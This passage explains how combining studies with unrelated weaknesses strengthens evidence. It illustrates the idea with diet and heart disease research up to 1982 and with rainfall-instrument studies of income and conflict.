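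Leamer illustrates this with the evidence on diet and heart disease available by 1982. Japanese people ate less cholesterol than Americans and had less heart disease, but the two countries differ in many other ways. Pigs on a high-cholesterol diet developed blocked arteries, but that result may not hold for people. The differences that could distort the comparison between countries have no obvious connection with the physiology of pigs, so the two findings together supported the link better than either did alone, and well enough to justify the expense of a randomised trial.

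The method requires judgement about which errors studies share. Two studies of how income affects conflict, one in Africa and one in India, use rainfall as an instrument for income. They look varied because they cover different people and decades, but both would go wrong if muddy roads keep rioters and rebels at home. A study of the same question that uses a fall in the world price of a country's main export avoids this problem, though it has other weaknesses.
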